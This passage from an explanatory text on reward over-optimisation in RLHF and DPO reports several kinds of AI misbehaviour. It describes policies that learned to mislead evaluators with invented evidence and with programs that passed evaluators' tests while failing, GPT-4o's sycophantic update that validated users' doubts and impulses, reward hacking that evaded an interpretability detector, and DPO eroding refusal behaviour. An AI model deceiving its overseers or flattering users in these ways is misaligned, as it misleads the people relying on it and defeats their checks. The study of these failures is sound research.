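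Both policies invented evidence, but the trained policy invented statistics and quotations that evaluators believed. It also argued consistently for one option, while the earlier policy might start by defending A and end by defending B. The trained policy's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on tests. These programs often passed every test the evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier policy's passed 58.3%, but only the earlier policy's program failed the evaluator's tests.

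Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the network's internal activity. Their detector did little better than chance on the policy trained with PPO, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared.

#### The dispute over the setup

Wen and colleagues present these results as the outcome of a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and disagree, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut the stories to 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. GPT-4o judged that between 86% and 89% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, and none of the story. So the policy usually had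 to guess, and the reward model could reward little except how convincing the guess sounded.

When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward model, the trained policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, had the policy reason before choosing, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased.

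They attribute the original failure to the missing information. But in one run, they kept the new model and prompts and removed the information again, and accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing information explains why a policy couldn't learn to be right, but something about the older model or its prompts must also have helped to make it worse.

Wen's team told critics that the flaws were part of the design, because a person with limited time can't check every answer against a long document either. That fairly describes much human rating, but the paper doesn't mention the cuts, and its human evaluators did have the passage. Even if the flaws were deliberate, a reward model with no access to the story is a special case, so the size of the effect on passages shouldn't be used as an estimate for RLHF in general.

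The critics' test was also limited. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain with the specific reward model, and they examined the programming task without rerunning its training. They found that the task's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, a limit that may have encouraged dense programs. Because most descriptions weren't cut off, the programming result has firmer support than the results on passages.

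The two tasks show different gaps. On passages, a repair that included giving the reward model the story made the policy more accurate, as one would expect of a modelling gap. On programs, the two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between evaluators, so a reward model could hardly have predicted the verdicts better. The policy had found programs that people approved of but that didn't work, much as the robot hand had found a pose that looked like a grasp. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, the policy improved and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

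### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

This kind of failure reached the public on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day. It explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) and, a few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

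In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the second, it said the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to that post, OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked helpful by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

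OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release of the sycophantic model. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the good test and trial results, and later called that the wrong decision. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence comes from testers' impressions.

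A user's thumbs-up differs from the comparisons that trained earlier assistants. Hired raters follow written instructions and usually judge replies to someone else. Users judge replies to themselves, so they are the ones being praised. They also see only one answer and may not find out for weeks whether the advice was good. Chandna and colleagues also see an important difference between optimising user feedback and optimising annotator feedback, and accept that optimising user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people.

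The flattery came mainly from the judgement gap. Users in the trial liked the responses, so a reward model that predicted their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings more accurately would have made the flattery worse. Fixing this required giving those ratings less influence or adding a different standard, such as a direct test for sycophancy.

Neither post gives the weight of the new signal, the results of the user trial or a comparison with the same update without the thumbs data. People outside OpenAI therefore can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data and how much from the other changes in the update.

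## Methods for limiting over-optimisation

OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o after it did well in the company's own tests. Developers can make a similar mistake when choosing a reward model, because a reward model that does well on the usual test may still train a poor policy.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. This test takes far less compute than training a policy. RewardBench was the first widely used collection of such comparisons. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a weak positive relationship between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy, but reward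 models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of reward models. Its 1,865 prompts come mostly from unpublished conversations with real users. For most prompts, the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. A separate set contains questions with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". For these, the model should score every right answer above every wrong one and give the right answers similar scores. The best reward model averaged 84.1% across six subject areas, but scored only 66.3% on following precise instructions.

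The new benchmark predicted best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers on standard tests of maths, coding and knowledge, and the benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the results. The benchmark predicted PPO results much less well. When the team trained policies with 17 reward models, those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good policies, and several of the highest scorers produced worse ones.

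Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to the reward models and the policy being trained from different models. Those reward models started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy was a version of Tulu 3, which has the same base model but different later training. Results also suffered when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. They advise developers to use the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to train their own from the same model family as their policy, instead of downloading the high-scoring model itself. All 17 experiments started from the same policy, so they don't show how much a shared starting model matters for other policies.

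### How two accurate models can teach differently

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the reward model's scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of these gaps using *reward variance*, which measures how widely the scores vary among the answers a policy is likely to give.

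Suppose a prompt has a poor, a fair and a good answer, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The policy gives them 50%, 49% and 1% of the time. If the policy has one adjustable weight for each answer, the first training step changes the weight of answer $i$ in proportion to

$$\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the answer's probability, $r_i$ its score and $\bar r$ the policy's average score. The table compares three made-up reward models. The last column gives the initial rate at which the true reward rises, for the same step size.

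| Reward model | Scores for poor, fair, good | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance | Initial rise in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2 | 3 of 3 | 0.27 | 0.123 |
| B | 0, 0.1, 2 | 3 of 3 | 0.04 | 0.013 |
| C | 0, 2, 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.99 | 0.245 |

Models A and B are both perfectly accurate and use the same range of scores, but training starts almost ten times as fast with A. This is because nearly all of B's score range lies between the fair answer and the good one, which the policy hardly ever gives. Best-of-n sampling would always select the same answer with either model.

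Model C ranks one pair of answers incorrectly, but the policy trained on it improves fastest at first because Model C gives the largest difference in reward between the two common answers. If training continues, the policy settles on the fair answer and never reaches the good one. Accuracy therefore matters more the longer training lasts.

Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance slows training, however accurate the reward model is. The time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold.

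They tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as the true reward. One of their other reward models ranked every answer in the same order as the true reward but with smaller gaps between the scores. Training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on models that ranked only about 60 to 65% of the policy's own answers correctly. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one learned reward worked better than training on the true reward, as had happened on the robot tasks in 2017. With longer training, the true reward stopped rising sooner under the learned rewards and sometimes fell.

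After one pass, the rise in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with the average of the two. The negative correlation with accuracy is partly due to the study's design, since the researchers deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward model with little variance. They note that the sign can change with the choice of reward models.

Accuracy also depends on where the test answers come from. A reward model trained entirely on comparisons from an existing dataset was right on 76% of pairs from that dataset but only 59% of pairs from the policy. One trained entirely on the policy's answers was right on 63% of the dataset pairs and 66% of the policy pairs. Policy training only uses the reward model on the policy's own answers, so a general benchmark can rank these two models in the wrong order. The best reward model also changed from one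 starting policy to another, so a single ranking cannot show which is best for every policy.

### Measuring over-optimisation directly

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tried to replace accuracy with a number for over-optimisation itself. They fitted the best-of-n curve from the gold-model experiments to the true reward, $f$, and to the reward model's score, $g$. Their measure is the area between the two curves, divided by the area under the true one:

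$$\gamma=\frac{\int_0^{k}|f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^{k}f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $k$ is the largest value of $x$ measured. Suppose the true curve is $0.8x-0.2x^2$, as in the earlier best-of-n example, and the score rises along the straight line $0.8x$. Up to 4 nats, the area between the curves is 0.53 and the area under the true curve is 1.07, so γ is 0.5. Up to 9 nats, γ is 1. A perfect reward model would have a γ of 0 at any distance.

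Kim and colleagues measured γ for 14 reward models on 500 maths problems, where the true reward is whether the answer is correct. γ explained more than 70% of the variation in the results of PPO training. It also correlated closely with the results of best-of-64 sampling, but that is less surprising, because both measure how often the top-scoring answer is right on the same problems.

Measuring γ took over 500,000 scored answers per reward model, so the team tried 16 designs for a comparison test that would predict it with less computation. The table gives the share of variation in γ that some of these designs explained. A reward model counted as right only if it scored every correct answer above every wrong one.

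| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Variation in γ explained |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a GPT-4 without RLHF | 3% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 82% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of a GPT-4o answer in different styles | 21% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from various models | 94% |
| Three, from various models | Three, from various models | 94% |

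RewardBench uses the design in the first row for maths. Its human-written solutions average 219 tokens and its machine-written ones 407, so a reward model can tell them apart by length without following the mathematics. Kim and colleagues recommend making correct and wrong answers as alike as possible in everything except correctness, and collecting several of each from many models.

The benchmark designs that best predicted γ were not the best at predicting PPO results. One design explained close to 90% of the variation in γ but 74% of the variation in results after PPO, compared with over 83% for another design. Kim and colleagues see this as another example of Goodhart's law and advise against tuning a benchmark to match γ. With only 14 reward models, though, the gap could easily be due to chance. Their design also predicted best-of-n results on code better than RewardBench did, but the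 relationship was not statistically significant on safety.

All these tests need a standard of correctness. Maths provides one, but when a benchmark is built from raters' preferences, a reward model that makes the same mistakes as the raters gets full marks.

### Ensembles

A reward model's errors partly reflect chance, such as the order in which training presented the comparisons. Several models trained separately should make different errors of this kind, and the 2017 experiments averaged three predictors for that reason. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the average with two more cautious rules. One rule takes the lowest score any member gives. The other subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

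$$R_{\min}=\min_i r_i,\qquad R_{\text{penalty}}=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the score from member $i$, $\bar r$ is the average over the $k$ members, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose three reward models score three answers to the same question. The first answer is sound. The second contains a strange phrase that only the third model overrates. The third is made up but stated confidently, and raters tended to believe answers like it, so all three models learned to reward them.

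| Answer | Scores | Average | Minimum | Penalty rule, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Strange phrase | 0.2, 0.3, 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | −0.06 |
| Confident invention | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

The average ranks the answer with the strange phrase above the sound answer, while both cautious rules rank the sound answer higher. All three rules fail on the confidently invented answer. Taking the minimum prevents over-optimisation only as long as at least one reward model in the ensemble doesn't overestimate the true reward.

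The formula for checking one reward model against another shows why. If each member's score is the answer's quality plus a shared error $b$ plus an individual error $e_i$, then

$$R_{\min}=q+b+\min_i e_i .$$

If all the reward models in an ensemble share an error, it remains in their minimum score and adds nothing to their disagreement. An ensemble can therefore correct only some of the errors in modelling raters' judgements. It can't correct raters' own mistakes if every member has learned them.

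Coste and colleagues tested the rules with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Each ensemble had five reward models, which trained on the same comparisons and differed only in the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, they reversed a random quarter of the labels to simulate disagreement among raters.

With best-of-n sampling, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single model, and by about 75% when some of the labels were reversed. The cautious rules for combining the models' scores showed no over-optimisation up to the best of 12,500 answers, but plain averaging did when the labels contained errors.

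Over-optimisation was harder to control with PPO. The cautious rules reduced it but didn't stop it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. The gold-model experiments of 2022 found that a KL penalty alone gave no better gold score at a given divergence. Coste and colleagues' result suggests that the penalty is more useful when something else has already made the reward harder to exploit.

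With noisy labels, disagreement among the ensemble's members grew about two and a half times when the policy trained on their average score, which suggests that the policy was shifting towards answers that some members overrated. Disagreement grew by only about 20% when the policy was penalised for it. Four members gave most of the benefit, and a fifth added little.

The experiment favoured ensembles in one respect, because the researchers chose the wrong labels at random. The mistakes therefore had no pattern for all five members to learn, such as human raters' preference for long answers. However, the members started from the same pretrained network, so they could share weaknesses from that pretraining. Members with different pretraining might share fewer.

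An ensemble also makes scoring more expensive, since every member has to read every answer. WARM, a 2024 method, avoids this by averaging the members' parameters instead of their scores. The result is one network that costs no more to run than a single reward model:

$$\bar\theta=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i$$

Averaging the parameters of two unrelated networks normally produces nonsense, so the members have to start from the same pretrained network and stay fairly close to it. If they do, a short calculation shows what the merged network computes. Each member's score is approximately

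$$r(\theta_i)\approx r(\bar\theta)+\nabla r(\bar\theta)\cdot(\theta_i-\bar\theta).$$

The differences $\theta_i-\bar\theta$ add up to zero, so averaging over the members leaves $r(\bar\theta)$. The merged network's score is therefore close to the average of the members' scores, and it smooths out individual errors as an average does. But merging discards the separate scores, so the developer can no longer take their minimum or measure their disagreement. In the three-model example, the merged network would give the strange phrase a score of roughly 1.5, and the confident invention would still come first.

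### A heavier penalty on rare answers

Ensembles change the reward. Another approach keeps the reward model and changes the restraint on the policy. A KL penalty can fail when a reward model makes rare but enormous errors, because a policy can exploit them with almost no divergence. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend penalising the *chi-squared divergence* instead. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference model $\rho$ that choose among whole answers, it is

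$$\chi^2(\pi,\rho)=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\rho(y)}-1 .$$

Like KL divergence, chi-squared divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model are identical. Because it squares the policy's probability for each answer, it grows much faster than KL divergence when the policy often gives answers that the reference model rarely gives.

| Change from the reference model | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
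|---|---|---|
| An answer goes from 50% to 90% | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| An answer goes from 0.1% to 50% | 2.76 | 249 |
| Answers with a probability of one in a million go to 1% | 0.08 | 100 |
| Answers with a probability of one in a trillion go to 0.01% | 0.002 | 10,000 |

The last two rows show the heavy-tailed example from *Catastrophic Goodhart*, with thresholds of 100 and 10,000. As the policy shifts towards rarer and more overrated answers, its KL divergence shrinks towards zero while its chi-squared divergence grows.

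A limit on chi-squared divergence also limits how much the reward model's errors can inflate the score. Let $e(y)$ be the amount by which the model overrates answer $y$, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of that error over the reference model's answers. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]-\mathbb{E}_\rho[e]=\sum_y\rho(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}-1\right)\bigl(e(y)-\mathbb{E}_\rho[e]\bigr)\ \le\ s\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi,\rho)} .$$

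If $s$ is 0.5 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.64, errors can account for at most 0.4 of any rise in the score. A policy whose average score has risen by 0.6 has therefore gained at least 0.2 in true reward.

The best policy under this penalty also has a different form. A KL penalty reweights the reference model's answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, which grows explosively with the score. A chi-squared penalty reweights them by a straight-line function of the score, and drops any answer for which that function is negative:

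$$\pi^*(y)=\rho(y)\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{r(y)-\mu}{2\beta}\right)$$

The constant $\mu$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example with a dull, a good and a garbled answer, the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1 has an average score of 0.89 and an average true reward of 0.46, and it gives the garbled answer 11% of the time. The best policy under a chi-squared penalty with β = 0.32 has the same average score, but its average true reward is 0.69 and it gives the garbled answer only 5% of the time.

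The example favours the chi-squared penalty because the rarest answer is also the worst. The penalty would have suppressed the third answer even if it had been excellent. Making a rare answer common gives a chi-squared divergence of 249, which could stop a policy from learning a correct method that the reference model almost never uses. The guarantee also requires an estimate of $s$, and a few very large errors can dominate $s$ without appearing in the sample a developer checks. If errors exceed $t$ with a probability of $1/t^2$, the standard deviation is infinite and the guarantee gives no finite bound.

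If the developer measures $e$ against raters' choices, the guarantee covers only the modelling gap. But it still limits how far the policy can move, which slows any shift towards answers that mislead raters, provided the reference model rarely gives such answers.

### Retraining the reward model

Developers can also keep the reward model up to date by retraining it, as Anthropic and Meta did every week or so. In each round, they have to decide how to combine the old comparisons with the new ones, which reward model or models to use, and whether to restart the policy from its original state or continue from the last round. In controlled simulations with AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for RLHF, over-optimisation tended to decrease over the rounds as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but the gains from each further round also became smaller. The formula for repeated rounds from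 the gold-model experiments does not predict this decrease in over-optimisation.

Restarting each round from the original policy was the safe choice, although it limits what optimisation can achieve because it discards useful changes from earlier rounds along with the exploits. Policies that started any other way often failed to recover from over-optimisation in an early round. One likely reason is that a policy that uses an exploit in nearly every answer produces few better answers for the new reward to reinforce.

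Collecting human labels makes each round slow and expensive. Huang and colleagues propose R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every training step without new human labels. It gives the reward model access to the policy's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that the policy's network computes internally as it processes a text. The researchers found that, in the deeper layers, answers with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than answers with different labels. Answers with similar hidden states also tended to receive similar scores. Hidden states change as training changes the policy, so they could help the reward model adjust to those changes.

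An ordinary reward model summarises the prompt and answer in a final list of numbers, $H$, and converts that list to a score. R2M adds a small module that uses the policy's hidden states to produce an updated summary, $\hat H$, and then mixes the two:

$$H_{\text{final}}=\omega H+(1-\omega)\hat H,\qquad \omega=\max\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos\frac{\pi t}{T},\ \Omega\right)$$

Here $t$ is the current step, $T$ is the total number of steps and $\Omega$ is a minimum weight for the original summary. The summary's weight starts at 100% and, unless $\Omega$ is larger, falls to 85% a quarter of the way through training and 50% at the halfway point.

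After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and uses them as a new comparison, with the higher-scoring answer as the winner. It trains only the added module and the scoring layer on these pairs, which adds little computation. A second term in the loss spreads out the scores for each prompt, because late in training the policy's answers become similar and the reward model scores them almost equally. Razin and colleagues showed that such low reward variance slows training.

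Adding R2M to RLOO raised win rates on a dialogue test by 5.2% to 8.0%, or by 2.9% to 6.1% after adjustment for length, so longer answers account for some of the improvement. On Reddit summaries, the win rate rose by 6.3%. Coste and colleagues measured gold scores instead of win rates and used different policies and data, so the results don't show whether R2M or an ensemble works better.

R2M derives its new comparisons from the reward model's own scores. If the reward model gives an exploit 3 and a sound answer 1, R2M labels the exploit as better and trains the reward model to widen the gap. The hidden states may help the reward model apply what it has learned to new kinds of answers, but they contain no new human judgement, and nothing in the procedure can reveal that people dislike what the policy now writes. New human labels can reveal that, but they can't reveal a mistake that the raters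 share.

### Capping a known exploit

If raters keep approving of a behaviour that the developer knows to be bad, as users did with GPT-4o's flattery, the developer can limit that behaviour directly. Meta did something like this for Llama 2-Chat by letting the safety score override the helpfulness score. This method requires a separate score for the part of the reward that needs limiting, but an ordinary reward model gives only a total.

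In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate a reward function from a policy that has already been through RLHF, without needing the original reward model. If a policy is optimal under a KL penalty, the reward for an answer to a given prompt is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model, up to scale and a constant. To learn this quantity, they train a network to pick out the trained policy's answer from a set in which all the other answers to the same prompt come from the starting model. If the network scores the trained policy's answer 2 and each of three others 0, it assigns a probability of $e^2/(e^2+3)$, or 71%, to the right choice.

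The researchers then break the reconstructed score into a sum of contributions from separate features. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, learns these features so that only a few are active in any one answer. The researchers also collect answers they know to be exploits and look for features that add unusually large amounts to their scores. For example, if a feature normally adds 0.5 to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds 1.1 for the exploits, it is three standard deviations above normal. The method flags any feature more than two standard deviations above normal.

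The flagged features make up the exploited part of the reward, $R_{\text{hack}}$, and the other features make up $R_{\text{clean}}$. A developer can train the policy again on the clean part alone or subtract a fixed multiple of the exploited part. Beigi and colleagues also propose a cap, which lets the policy maximise the clean part as long as the average exploited part stays below a ceiling $\epsilon$. A multiplier $\lambda$ enforces it:

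$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{clean}}]-\lambda\bigl(\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{hack}}]-\epsilon\bigr),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+a\,(\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{hack}}]-\epsilon)\bigr)$$

If the exploited part averages 1.0 at first, the ceiling is 0.15 and the step size $a$ is 0.1, the first update raises λ by 0.085. The penalty keeps growing until the average falls below the ceiling, then shrinks. A developer doesn't have to guess the right penalty in advance, but must choose the ceiling. Because the ceiling applies to an average, a policy could meet a ceiling of 0.15 with a contribution of 5 from 3% of its answers and none from the rest, even if those 3% were dangerous.

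Beigi and colleagues tested the method on excessive length, needless refusals and over-optimisation against a gold model. The reconstructed rewards correlated with the real ones at 0.89 or higher, and the flagged features identified exploits with a precision above 90%. The repairs reduced the exploits and kept other abilities within 3% of the original policy's.

Unlike an ensemble or a chi-squared penalty, a cap can correct raters' mistakes, because the examples of exploits can come from someone who knows more than the raters did. For example, a developer could collect flattering replies that users had liked and cap the features behind them. But the method can address only the kinds of exploit that somebody has already recognised. To use it on the faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators wrote, somebody would first have to discover that the programs didn't work.

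## Training on preferences without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. Ensembles, heavier penalties and caps keep the reward model and are meant to make it harder to exploit. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, mainly to avoid the heavy computation and instability of reinforcement learning. They left open whether DPO would also over-optimise.

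### From a reward to a loss on the policy

Under a KL penalty, the best policy is the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, as the derivation for the summary experiments showed. Solving that equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x).$$

The normalising term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which is far too many to compute. But it is the same for every answer to that prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. If $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the other, then

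$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\rho(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\rho(y_l\mid x)},$$

and $Z(x)$ has cancelled. DPO puts the policy being trained, $\pi$, in place of the unknown best policy and applies the usual reward-model loss:

$$\text{loss}=-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-h}},\qquad h=\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\rho(y_w\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\rho(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

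The quantity $\beta\ln(\pi/\rho)$ is the policy's *implicit reward* for an answer, so one network both writes answers and scores them. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, an implicit reward can represent any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model, apart from a constant for each prompt. That constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so $h$ is 0 and the loss on a comparison is 0.693. If β = 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, then $h=0.1\times(\ln 2-\ln\tfrac12)=0.139$. The predicted chance that the rater picks the preferred answer rises to 53.5%, and the loss falls to 0.626. A prediction of 73% would require the ratio between the two probabilities to grow by a factor of about 22,000. For a 100-token preferred answer, raising the probability of each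 token by only about 10% is enough.

Each update pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the other answer down, with a weight of $1/(1+e^{h})$. The weight is 0.88 for a pair that the policy currently ranks wrongly, with $h=-2$, and 0.12 for a pair with $h=2$. Without this weighting, the policy's writing could become incoherent.

### What remains of the 2017 design

DPO replaces the three simultaneous processes used in 2017 with a single pass over a fixed set of comparisons. It removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop. It also removes feedback on current behaviour, since the policy generates no answers during training for raters to judge. It keeps the pairwise choices and the Bradley–Terry formula, as well as the reference model and the coefficient β from the 2019 work.

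For over-optimisation, the loss of online feedback is the most worrying change, since that feedback had prevented the endless rallies in Pong.

### Over-optimisation in direct methods

The 2024 study *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, looked for over-optimisation in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. All three use the gap $h$, but they apply different losses to it:

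| Gap $h$ | DPO: $-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-h}}$ | IPO: $(h-1)^2$ | SLiC: $\max(0,1-h)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 4 | 0 |

Widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses always lowers the DPO loss. The SLiC loss stops falling once the gap reaches 1, and the IPO loss rises if the gap grows past 1.

The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used seven values of β to let the policies move different distances from the reference model. To measure true quality, they had GPT-4 compare each policy's summaries with those in the dataset for 256 held-out posts. GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, though in the 2023 DPO experiments it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another.

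With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Policies with a loose restraint usually did best after a quarter of the comparisons, then got worse while their divergence kept growing. The decline began well before the end of the first pass through the data, so repeated passes can't explain it. IPO was the least affected, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline.

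The smallest model moved furthest and over-optimised almost immediately. In the gold-model experiments, policy size had made little difference and larger reward models had helped. The results are consistent because under DPO the policy and the reward model are the same network, so a smaller policy is also a smaller reward model.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve also fitted the win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well as their curve, so the data support a rise and fall in win rate without showing which of these two formulas is right.

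DPO tends to exaggerate a preference for long answers, but adding a length penalty when training the 2.8-billion-parameter model did not prevent the decline in win rate. The penalty changed the relation between divergence and win rate, and may have made the decline worse. The usual training statistics didn't reveal the decline either. Within each model size, the accuracy of the implicit reward had no visible relation to the win rate, so a developer who watched only the loss wouldn't know when to stop training.

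### Probability on answers nobody compared

A policy can over-optimise without an explicit reward model because the comparisons say nothing about most of the answers it could write. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reference model gives A and B 45% each and C 10%. One rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared C. The loss is lowest when training has changed A and B by the same factor. These two policies therefore have exactly the same loss:

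| Policy | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0.07 nats |
| Extreme | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% | 2.22 nats |

An explicit KL penalty would subtract $2.22\beta$ points from the extreme policy, which would need a high score for C to offset them. The DPO loss is computed without C, so it includes no such penalty. The extreme policy is still optimal for its own implicit reward, but that reward is now far higher for C than for A or B, and no comparison supports the difference.

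This example, adapted from the 2024 study, shows only what the loss permits. Training that started at the reference model would stay there, because the loss is already at its minimum. So the researchers also trained a small network that chose one of three actions at each of three steps. It first imitated three sequences and then learned from one comparison. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of probability to sequences outside the data, although DPO's results varied a lot between runs.

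Like DPO, a separate reward model has to estimate the value of answers nobody compared, so both methods have the modelling gap. But a developer can test a separate model on new answers and correct its mistakes before using it to train the policy. Under DPO, a wrong estimate directly changes what the policy writes. DPO also leaves the judgement gap unchanged, because it trains the policy on the same human choices, including those in which raters preferred flattery or a confident mistake.

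### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO compares relative changes in probability, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely. If the preferred answer's probability halves and the other's falls to an eighth of its starting value, $h$ is again $0.1\times\ln 4=0.139$. The loss is 0.626, the same as when the preferred answer had become twice as likely. The probability lost by both answers moves to answers outside the pair.

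In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement*. They produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became more likely.

Their explanation starts from the list of numbers, or vector, by which a language model represents each word. A DPO update moves the model's internal state along the difference between the vectors of the preferred and rejected words. Whatever the two words have in common cancels out. In a made-up example, the first number stands for agreement and the second for plainness:

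| Word | Vector | Change in raw score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 1) | 0 | 85% | 69% |
| Never | (−2, 0) | −2 | 10% | 1% |
| Yes | (1, 1) | +2 | 5% | 30% |

Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (1, 1), which is also the vector for "Yes". The update widens the gap between "No" and "Never", as intended, but it raises "Yes" the most.

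The same effect can undo safety training. When the researchers used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Pairs of answers with similar internal representations contributed most to the displacement. Removing those pairs prevented the failure more effectively than adding a term that rewards imitation of the preferred answers.

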